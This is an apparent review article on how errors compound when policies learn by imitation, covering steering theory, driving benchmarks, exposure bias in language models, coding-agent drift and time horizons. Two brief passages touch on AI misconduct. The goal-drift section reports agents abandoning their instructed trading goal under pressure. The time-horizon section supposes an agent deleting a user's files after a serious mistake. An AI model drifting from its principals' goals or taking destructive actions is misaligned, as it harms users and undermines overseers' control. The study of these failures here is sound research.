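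There is probably no fast method that does nearly as well. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even for a simple class of language models, a fast method that kept C almost constant would have to recover a hidden rule about odd and even sums from answers that are sometimes wrong, which cryptographers believe is hard. This leaves open whether a fast method could achieve an intermediate factor such as √T. For models with only two tokens, they give a method that learns blocks of K tokens together and reduces C to about T/K, but its running time rises steeply with K. The hardness result does not apply if the learner can see the probability that the expert gave to each token, as it often can in distillation.

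### Why steering is different

All of these guarantees assume that the learner can sometimes match the expert's action exactly. This is possible with tokens, but a steering angle is continuous, and a learner that predicts 2.001 degrees when the driver chose 2 has not matched it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner sees n exact samples of a smooth curve. It can predict new points to within about 1/n and still have no chance of predicting any of them exactly.

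If every steering angle is slightly off, the error rate ε is 1, and the quadratic bound of T² exceeds the highest possible cost. The Hellinger bound fails too, because D² takes its maximum value of 2 for two deterministic policies that always differ by a thousandth of a degree. Dividing the steering range into a finite set of angles makes exact matches possible again but introduces rounding errors, which can grow in the same way as other errors.

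The size of the error is what matters for steering, along with what the system does to it. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that are *exponentially stable*, which means that the effect of a disturbance fades by a constant factor per step:

Deviation after t steps ≤ C·ρᵗ · initial deviation, with ρ < 1

Here C is a constant of the system, unrelated to the approximation factor. The systems in their main theorem are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even under these seemingly ideal conditions for imitation, the learner's error in use can be at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's states, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

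The theorem applies to *simple* policies, which respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state. It holds for any method of training on demonstrations alone, even if the learner knows the cost function.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The two experts' demonstrations look the same, but each expert's way of correcting deviations would destabilise the other system. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert. Any simple policy that imitates the demonstrations closely will amplify deviations in at least one system.

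### An illustration with a car's lateral offset

A simplified car, which is an illustration and not an example from the paper, shows why demonstrations can leave the correction undetermined. Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre, and suppose that at each step the policy moves the car sideways by k times that distance:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k·xₜ = (1 + k)·xₜ

A policy steers back towards the centre if k is negative and away from it if k is positive. If the driver stayed exactly at the centre throughout the recording, x and the correction were both 0. Every value of k fits these data perfectly, so we cannot determine even the sign of k from the recording. Now suppose a gust of wind pushes the car 1 cm to the side. At 25 steps a second, the 60 steps in the table take 2.4 seconds.

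| Learned correction per step | Loss on the recording | Offset after 60 steps | Offset after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% the wrong way (k = 0.05) | 0 | 19 cm | 1.3 m |
| None (k = 0) | 0 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 5% the right way (k = −0.05) | 0 | 0.5 mm | 0.06 mm |

A real recording of driving would include bends and small deviations, from which a learner could probably tell which way to steer. The systems in the theorem are harder to learn because the demonstrations don't indicate at all which correction is right. However, a deviation in these systems would fade if the learner did nothing, which makes them easier than driving in that respect.

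A policy with memory can solve the simplified problem by making one correction, checking whether the offset grew or shrank, and reversing direction if it grew. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a similar strategy for a one-dimensional system whose response has an unknown sign. They also show that alternating between the two possible corrections works, because one of the two is always right.

When they trained ordinary behaviour cloning on a system of the kind used in their proof, its loss on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while its error in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than the learned policies because the system was stable and random errors did not build up. This system was deliberately constructed as a worst case. The walking figure in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, but longer runs barely hurt its performance. Errors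 can therefore grow exponentially in systems that look harmless, but they do not always do so.

Simchowitz and colleagues show a much stronger result for systems that are unstable without control. They construct a family of such systems in which the error grows at least in proportion to 2ᵀ, up to a ceiling, for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations. At that rate, ten steps multiply an error by about 1,000. Memory and randomness do not help if the state has enough dimensions, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

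### Spread-out demonstrations

The result for unstable systems holds only when the demonstrations leave some directions unexplored. If they are sufficiently spread out, ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth. This requires the expert's states to vary in every direction at each step after the first, with a probability that changes smoothly across states. Only a small share of the states may lie near or beyond the edge of the well-covered region. The expert must also keep the system stable, and the expert's and learner's policies must both be smooth. Under these conditions, if the training error is small enough, the error in use is at most a constant times T times the sum of the training error and a term for the poorly covered share.

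In the lane example, recordings at offsets between 30 cm left and 30 cm right would provide the needed variation. If a policy steered the wrong way, its steering would differ from the driver's in almost every picture, so training would correct it. Engineers may have to add this variation themselves, for instance by disturbing the car while the expert drives.

### Action chunking

When the system is stable without control, a change to the policy called *action chunking* can be enough to prevent errors from growing exponentially. The policy observes the state once, predicts several actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. Robot engineers had already adopted the technique when Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved this result in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

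Each time a policy observes the state, it can react wrongly to a deviation. Between observations, a stable system shrinks the deviation by itself. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a wrong reaction triples the deviation and that each step then shrinks it by 10%. A policy that observes the state at every step multiplies the deviation by 2.7 each time. If it observes the state only once per chunk of 11 steps, each chunk multiplies the deviation by 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94, and the deviation gradually disappears. If a wrong reaction multiplied the deviation by nine instead, chunks of 21 steps would be enough, so the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

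The theorem bounds the learned policy's error when deployed by a constant times its error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. It requires that the system is stable without control, that the policies do not react too abruptly, and that the chunks exceed a length that depends logarithmically on the system's constants. The predicted chunks must also be consistent, meaning that the learned policy would stabilise the system implied by its predictions, even if that system does not resemble the real one.

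The policy has to execute the chunk as well as predict it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool. Their policies predicted several actions at a time, and they varied how many the arm executed before the next observation. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate considerably, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. The arm suits chunking because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them, which makes the combined system stable.

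HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance. In a system that is unstable without control, a small deviation grows while the policy carries out a chunk of actions without new observations. Zhang and colleagues show that such systems need different training data, and that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording can provide it.

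A car that receives steering angles is not stable in the required sense either. If it points slightly away from the lane direction, it keeps drifting sideways until someone corrects the steering, so longer chunks would increase the error. Chunking is more promising if the policy outputs a path and a separate controller keeps the car on it.

### Which driving lessons apply to text

The exponential results depend on the learner never being able to match the expert's actions exactly and not knowing how the system will respond to its own. Neither condition holds in ordinary text generation, because the model can choose exactly the token that a writer would have chosen, and that token is always added to the end of the context. A car that drifts out of its lane a little faster at each step is therefore a poor guide to how generated text goes wrong, although many accounts of exposure bias use the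 comparison.

For text, the theory suggests that drift comes from limits of the model and its data. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and users often judge an answer as a whole, so text generation roughly meets two of the conditions under which errors do not grow with length. The remaining condition, realizability, is doubtful because the model may be unable to represent the distribution that produced its training text. If this misspecification is the main cause of drift, a larger model trained on the same text should drift less at a given length, and a small model distilled from a large one should be especially prone to drift. If the main cause is too few training texts, adding more should reduce drift without any change to the objective.

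The guarantee also applies only to text sampled at the model's own probabilities from prompts like those in the training data, which is narrower than everyday use. Always picking the most probable token is a different policy from the one fitted in training, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Agents fall between the two cases. Their commands consist of tokens, which a learner can match exactly, but how a website or computer will respond is often unknown. The theorems on exponential error growth do not apply to agents directly. The quadratic bound still does, and a single wrong command can affect everything that follows.

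Varied demonstrations carry over from steering to language-model agents more easily than action chunking does. With chunking, an agent could issue ten commands before reading any of the replies, but this would help only if its environment tended to undo its mistakes in the meantime. A command line does not, so if the first command opens the wrong folder, the other nine run there too.

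## Measuring drift in cars, text and agents

Training loss is measured only on the expert's states, so it can be low even when the policy drifts. To detect drift, researchers have to let the policy act and compare the outcome with what they would expect from the loss.

Engineers test driving policies in two ways. An *open-loop* test replays a recorded drive and compares the policy's prediction at each moment with what the driver did. A *closed-loop* test puts the policy in control, usually in a simulator, and scores the resulting drive. Researchers have often relied on open-loop tests to rank policies because they are cheap, repeatable and safe.

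### Similar errors, different driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) examines how well open-loop error predicts closed-loop driving. The researchers trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town, varying the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the network depth and the loss. Each network received a camera image and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", while an automated expert controlled the speed. They then compared each network's squared steering error on recorded drives with its success rate on trips through a second town.

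Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. In the town used for training, a network trained on 5 hours of data had a squared error of 0.0005 and completed 60% of its trips. One trained on 25 hours had a higher error, 0.0007, but completed 76%. In another comparison, two networks had similar errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A single large mistake at a junction can cause a crash but hardly changes an error averaged over thousands of frames.

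The average also ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is travelling at 10 metres per second with its steering off by half a degree. If the error alternates between left and right, the car wobbles slightly around the correct path. If the error is always to the left and nothing corrects it, the car is about 4 metres off course after five seconds, even though the squared error is the same in both cases.

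Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried adding up the signed errors over successive steps, weighted by speed, but this did not improve the correlation. The summed errors still assume that the car returns to the expert's path at every frame. Changing the test situations worked better. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included noise in the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from three cameras. The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after it has turned away from the road. An open-loop test can detect part of the problem if it includes situations that require correction.

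### Good forecasts and bad driving

On some benchmarks, better open-loop scores correlate with worse driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. A planner outputs the path the car should follow. The open-loop score measures how closely this path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. All scores run from 0 to 100.

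| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written rule for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 76–77 |
| PlanCNN | Learned from an overhead image of the scene | 64 | 72–73 |
| Urban Driver | Learned from the shapes of roads and vehicles | 82 | 50–53 |
| PDM-Open | Learned from the lane's centreline and the car's recent motion | 86 | 50–54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 92–93 |
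| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned changes to the later part of the path | 84 | 92–93 |

The ranges in the last column cover two versions of the test, one where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and one where they react. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score but is among the worst at driving. In one scenario it correctly predicted the human driver's lane, but when it controlled the car, it extrapolated its own small errors and eventually left the road.

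PDM-Hybrid drives exactly as PDM-Closed does, because the car's controller uses only the first two seconds of the planned path and the learned changes start after that. Those changes still double the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the learned component change the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

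Drift explains only part of the disagreement. IDM scores poorly in the open-loop test partly because it may choose a different lane from the human driver, which can be safe. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists four causes of the mismatch: this penalty on valid alternatives, changes in the states the policy encounters, the lack of reactions from other road users in open-loop tests, and controller and simulator details that affect only closed-loop results.

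*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, attributes the poor closed-loop results of learned planners to situations absent from their training data. It also notes that the reactive traffic follows much the same rule as the rule-based planner IDM, which may give IDM an advantage. However, IDM scored about as well with recorded traffic in Dauner and colleagues' tests, so this similarity cannot explain its whole lead.

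### Better predictors of closed-loop driving

Researchers later looked for open-loop measures that better predict driving performance. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving network on simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score combined the distance completed with penalties for infractions. Two error measures that had done well in the study by Codevilla and colleagues had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score.

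A measure that gave more weight to errors in uncertain moments reached a correlation of 0.69. The researchers estimated uncertainty by running the same network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its predictions varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. The improvement makes sense if uncertainty marks the rare or difficult moments when a policy is most likely to fail, although the researchers also optimised how the measure combined different kinds of error.

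*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for more recent systems. Across seven of them, the rank correlation between the distance error of the predicted path and the driving score was −0.36. Lower error tended to go with better driving, but with only seven systems the relationship could easily be due to chance. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a predicted four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Its combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems.

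Wang and colleagues suggest that a "snowball effect" may account for part of the remaining gap. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds. On a long route, the same slowness may make it miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time. This differs from the compounding in the quadratic bound because the car can lose that time without entering an unfamiliar situation or becoming more likely to make a mistake.

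Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, found much closer agreement between the two kinds of test. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving. The models divide movement into discrete tokens and learn by teacher forcing, as language models do. As training computation increased, both the open-loop error and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell.

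Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared models with different designs and objectives, whereas theirs varied only the scale. A lower loss may therefore be a good sign within one family of models but less useful for choosing between families. They also suspect that discrete tokens limit compounding by hiding small errors of precision, which fits the theoretical difference between tokens and continuous steering. But every simulation lasted 30 seconds, so the study did not measure how quickly errors grow on longer drives.

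More data also helps less as the training set grows. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a behaviour-cloned model's closed-loop results improved with more training scenes but approached a plateau at about 20,000 scenes. This may be because additional recordings mostly repeat situations the model already handles, or because of a limit in the model itself.

### Excess error in generated text

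The usual open-loop measure for a language model is *perplexity*, calculated from the average log loss on human-written text. A model with low perplexity predicts the next token well when a person wrote all the previous ones. Arora and colleagues measured what happens when the model generates the previous tokens itself.

Their measure compares the loss in use with the loss that the model would have if its errors did not accumulate. Let ε be the model's average divergence from the expert per token on human text. Over the first *l* tokens, a model that did equally well on its own text would have a total loss of *l*ε. The excess is the percentage above this:

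Excess error = 100 × (loss in use over *l* tokens − *l*ε) / *l*ε

For example, if ε is 0.1 and the loss over 500 generated tokens is 80, the expected total without accumulation is 50, so the excess is 60%. An excess of zero would mean that conditioning on its own text does not increase the model's loss.

Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens up to a length of 512 tokens. The excess percentage grew almost linearly with length, so the total loss grew almost quadratically. Perplexity hardly reflected this growth. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on human text, because the two differ only by a constant, but a correlation of 0.40 with the average loss per token during generation.

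Although the growth was near-quadratic, the total loss that Arora and colleagues measured exceeded the linear amount by only 25% to 70%, depending on how the program chose each token from the model's probabilities. At 500 tokens, the quadratic bound would allow a total loss 500 times the linear amount, an excess of 49,900%.

| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
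| Greedy: always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search: keep the five most probable continuations at each step | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sample from the model's own probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sample from flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sample from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sample from the top tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |

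The repetition score measures how much of the text consists of repeated four-token sequences, and human text scores 0.03. In one greedy continuation, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade on 23 December.

Arora and colleagues argue that the choice of decoding method cannot change the error on human text, so differences in quality must come from accumulated error. This argument does not fully isolate exposure bias, because even a model with perfect probabilities could write unnatural text if it always chose the most probable token. The estimate least affected by this problem, 39%, comes from sampling from the model's own probabilities.

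A larger weakness is that nobody knows the true probabilities with which people write, so Arora and colleagues used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as a substitute for the human expert. Because both models are versions of GPT-2, they may share errors, which the measurement misses. The substitute also has to assign probabilities to repetitive machine-written text that may be unlike its training data, so its probabilities are least reliable where drift would be worst.

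### The self-recovery dispute

He, Zhang and colleagues had already reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a simpler experiment in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019). They gave models openings of up to 100 words, written either by people or by the model itself, and compared the continuations. If a model's own text misleads it, it should continue human writing better than its own.

Replacing the model's own opening with a human one barely changed the score of its continuation. Across five automatic measures of quality and diversity, a transformer's score after a human opening was between 0.998 and 1.010 times its score after its own opening. In a second test, an existing model replaced the human writers as the expert, so the researchers had the expert's true probabilities. The learner's error in predicting the next word was at most 2.7% larger after its own text than after the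 expert's, and the gap did not grow with the length of the opening.

The models still produced fairly good sentences after an opening whose words had been shuffled, and their output kept some basic grammar even after a string of random words. Tianxing He and colleagues called this *self-recovery* and suggested that it offsets the harm from exposure bias.

The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues tested openings of up to 100 words and mainly scored short continuations, whereas Arora and colleagues followed the text for 512 tokens. If the excess grew linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 8% at 100. That is still more than He and colleagues found, but the studies used different models and measures of distance. Automatic quality scores can also miss a loss of meaning, which is why He and colleagues added human ratings. It is easier to recover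 grammar after a jumble of words than to return to the original argument.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questioned whether exposure bias is a separate problem. A model with enough capacity can match the training distribution under ordinary teacher forcing, and the text it generates would then look like the training text. Schmidt concluded that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by some standard other than likelihood.

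Test-set likelihood is a poor measure of this failure. If a model gives the same probability to a sensible new sentence and a garbled one, and neither is in the test set, both lower the test score equally, because each takes probability away from the sentences in the test set. Schmidt therefore saw many remedies for exposure bias as forms of regularisation, meaning changes to training that help a model handle new cases. Foster and colleagues' later guarantee for log loss partly supports this view, since under it errors in use also come from limited data and from models that cannot represent the expert.

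These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and the texts short. Neither side was right in general, because in the running-sum test of Sinha and colleagues, earlier mistakes harmed some newer models but not others. Repetition has not disappeared either. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to classify the failed runs of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. In 21% of these runs the agent never submitted a solution, and in more than half of those it was stuck in a loop.

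### Drift in the histories of software agents

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far a learner moves away from its expert during a task. The task was to fix a bug in a codebase by reading files, running commands and submitting a change, which can take as many as 80 turns. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the learners were two language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the expert's recorded runs.

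The state of such an agent includes everything in its context, so the researchers compared whole histories. They ran each model 50 times on 10 problems. After every turn, a separate model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*, which places texts with similar content close together. The researchers then took groups of ten embeddings from the learner and ten from the expert, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group, and calculated the Fréchet distance between them:

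d² = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups, C₁ and C₂ describe how the embeddings spread around those averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero if both the averages and the spreads match.

Both learners' distance from the expert fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between random groups of the expert's own runs stayed very low. The learners therefore ended up in different situations from the expert despite being trained to copy it.

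The distance from the expert can grow even when the number of mistakes does not. A learner that fixes the bug in a different but valid way also moves away from the expert. Each history contains all the earlier turns, so a detour at turn 12 still affects the embedding at turn 40, even if the learner has recovered. Late turns also come only from runs that haven't finished by then, which may be the ones going badly. The measurement is good evidence of covariate shift, but showing that the shift causes failures requires an experiment that changes the histories or the training data.

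### Keeping a goal over a long run

Researchers can also look for drift without an expert for comparison, by checking whether an agent still follows its original instructions late in a run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal at the start of a simulated stock-trading task and then exposed them to pressure towards a competing goal.

All the agents drifted to some extent. The best one, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the context grew longer, the agents became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models and found most of them robust under pressure, although many drifted when they had to continue a run in which a weaker agent had already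 drifted.

In these results, a good agent can hold a goal over a context hundreds of times longer than the texts in the early exposure-bias studies. This fits poorly with a gradual accumulation of small errors, which would eventually make every long run lose its goal. One likely reason the agent keeps its goal is that the original instruction remains in the context, where the agent can consult it at every step. A car that has drifted out of its lane has no such record of where it should be, unless the road markings are still in view.

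### Constant failure rates

Comparing a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths provides a broader test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of METR's early results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

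P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% success rate, and one three times as long has 12.5%. Ord attributes this to longer tasks having more subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task. The formula has the same form as LeCun's, but with length measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens.

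If small errors made later fatal errors more likely, the failure rate would rise with the length of the task, and success would fall faster than Ord's formula predicts. METR's early data suggest the opposite. Under a constant failure rate, a model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. METR found that the tasks had to be roughly a fifth as long. Success therefore fell faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones than the formula predicts.

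A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate decline with length even if the agent never recovers from errors, so a declining rate alone is not evidence of recovery. Suppose an agent never recovers and has a constant failure rate on each half of the tasks, with a 50% horizon of 15 minutes on one half and four hours on the other. Its 80% horizon over all the tasks is about 10 minutes and its 50% horizon about 45 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the tasks on which the agent still succeeds at greater lengths are mostly the easy ones.

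### Horizons of up to 27 hours

The growth of time horizons is strong evidence that compounding error has not limited agents to short tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

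Under Ord's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 8.7 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about 23 minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still be unreliable. These figures are illustrative, since even the early data did not fit the formula exactly.

The growth does not reveal whether agents make fewer mistakes or repair more of them. If an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate and repairs a fixed share of them, only the unrepaired ones count towards failure:

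Failure rate = mistake rate × share of mistakes not repaired

An agent that never repairs its mistakes can raise its horizon from one hour to 27 hours either by making 1/27 as many mistakes or by making as many as before and repairing 96% of them. Both changes produce the same success rate at every task length, so pass-or-fail results alone cannot distinguish them. A score given only at the end also doesn't show what the agent does after a fatal error. An agent that stops after its first serious mistake gets the same zero as one that goes on to delete the user's files.

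To measure recovery, researchers can record when each mistake occurs and whether the agent later corrects it, or introduce a mistake on purpose and compare the outcome with an undisturbed run. Recovery also depends on the feedback a task provides. A coding agent can detect a mistake from a failing test or an error message, but a false statement in a report may produce no signal. A long horizon on software tasks therefore may not carry over to work without such feedback.

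These curves also don't measure how far imitation alone would go. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, so a 27-hour horizon reflects the whole combination of training methods and tools. Behaviour cloning on its own might have a much shorter horizon.

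## When a model's own past actions mislead it

Many policies can observe their own past actions. A language model's context contains every token it has generated, and a driving policy can infer what the car just did from its speed or from earlier camera images. The past actions in the training data are the expert's, and they are a good guide to what the expert did next. When the policy follows the same pattern with its own past actions, which include its mistakes, it can prolong those mistakes or make new ones.

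This problem is easy to confuse with covariate shift, because in both cases the policy has a low training loss but performs poorly in use. Under covariate shift, the policy reaches states that are missing from the recordings, whereas a policy that relies on its past actions can fail even in a state the recordings cover, such as waiting at a light that has just turned green.

### The light on the dashboard

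In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two policies are trained on the same drives, one with the dashboard in view and one with it covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the policy that can't see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, so it never starts to brake for a pedestrian.

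The light is an effect of braking, but it still predicts the driver's next action very well, because someone who is braking now is usually still braking a fraction of a second later. Mistaking an effect of the expert's actions for a cause of them is called *causal confusion*. Its typical symptom is that a policy performs worse when it has more information.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this symptom in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Some policies received the previous action as input, shown in the games as a small number in a corner of the screen, and others did not. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. With more demonstrations, the policies without the previous action approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policies with the previous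 action had lower loss on held-out recordings but played worse.

Another team's earlier driving results in the video game Grand Theft Auto V show the same pattern. A policy that saw the car's recent path had a lower error on held-out recordings than one that did not (0.834 vs. 0.989), but it drove worse. Its distance score was 145, compared with 269 for the other policy, and it had more interventions (2.9 vs. 1.3) and about twice as many collisions.

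### Cars that stay stopped

The most common by-product of this kind is the expert's previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver releases the brake.

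Suppose the recording shows 20 seconds of waiting and 20 seconds of driving, at 25 frames a second. On this recording, the copycat policy is wrong on one frame in 1,000, the same error rate (ε = 0.001) as in the earlier worked example. When it controls the car, it never moves off, so it is wrong on all 500 frames after the light changes. The first error happens in a state that the driver also visited. The car reaches a state that the recordings lack only later, as it sits at the green light for several seconds.

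Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from what it observes. To test this, they cloned experts on six simulated movement tasks, giving each learner the two most recent observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its last nine actions alone. On all six tasks, the learner was more predictable than the expert. The error in predicting the learner's actions was about a fortieth of the expert's for a humanoid and about a third for the runner HalfCheetah. The more predictable the learner was relative to its expert, the lower its reward tended to be, and some HalfCheetah learners never started to run.

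A car's current speed can be enough to reveal its previous action. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies that received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the recorded driving, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame, so the policies learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. As a result, the car stops too often and has trouble starting again, which the researchers call the *inertia problem*. They counted a failed trip as a case of inertia if, when time ran out, the car had been still with no throttle for at least eight seconds.

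The share of trips that failed through inertia grew with the amount of training data, and in most test conditions policies trained on 10 hours of driving did better than those trained on 100. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the extra hours mostly repeated common behaviour and added little variety. A dataset with a hundred times as many red lights would also have a hundred times as many frames in which the copycat rule is right, so the rule's error rate would not change.

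Researchers can reduce the problem without collecting new kinds of data. Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so it would rely less on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in normal traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to move off. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The second network also received the current action, so the policy lost only the information about the previous action that it did not need to choose the current one.

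### Actions as evidence of what the expert knew

A copycat car relies on the wrong cue even though the traffic light is visible. Past actions can also mislead a policy that has learned every probability correctly, if the expert knew something the policy does not. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The learner studies many such games but never sees the information the expert had.

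The learner does well as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert chooses box 1, the learner correctly concludes that the prize is there. When the learner plays instead, it picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to the history and applies the same rule, so it is again certain that the prize is in box 1. The correct probability is still one half, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

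The two calculations differ by one factor. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o what the player then sees:

Conditioning on an observed action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening with one's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) marks an action that the learner chose itself. The second line omits P(a | θ), the evidence that an expert's choice provides about θ, because the learner's own choice provides no such evidence. Both lines keep the last factor, so the learner can still learn from the effects of its action.

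Ortega and colleagues call the error a *self-delusion*. They imagine a restaurant assistant that keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a human waiter says this, it is evidence about the menu, because the waiter has read the menu. The assistant generated the sentence because it was probable, but then treats it as equally good evidence.

A similar problem can arise in driving if a recorded driver stops for a pedestrian who is not visible in the camera footage. The stop is good evidence that something is in the way. A policy that stops by mistake may treat its own stop as the same evidence and keep waiting. The problem disappears if the learner observes everything that the expert's choice depended on, because its past actions then add no information. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations can come close to this.

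### One mistake and a careless author

One of the hidden facts in ordinary text is who is writing. Suppose 90% of authors are careful and get 1% of their statements wrong, and the other 10% are careless and get 30% wrong. A perfect model of their texts has to use the statements so far to estimate which kind of author is writing.

| Statements so far | Probability of a careless author | Chance that the next statement is wrong |
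|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.9% |
| One wrong | 77% | 23% |
| Two wrong | 99% | 30% |
| One wrong, then ten correct | 9% | 3.7% |

These predictions are right for human text, where the 100 statements after a wrong first statement contain 23 errors on average instead of 4. A model that continues the text by sampling from these probabilities makes just as many errors, whether an author or the model made the first mistake.

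A perfect model that wrote every statement itself would do no worse than the people who wrote its training data. One text in ten would be careless, as in that data, and the average error rate would be 3.9%. The harm comes from mistakes that those people would not have made, for instance because the model is imperfect or the user's prompt contains an error. Each such mistake makes the text look more like a careless author's, so the model becomes more likely to make further errors, even when its response to the mistake matches human statistics exactly.

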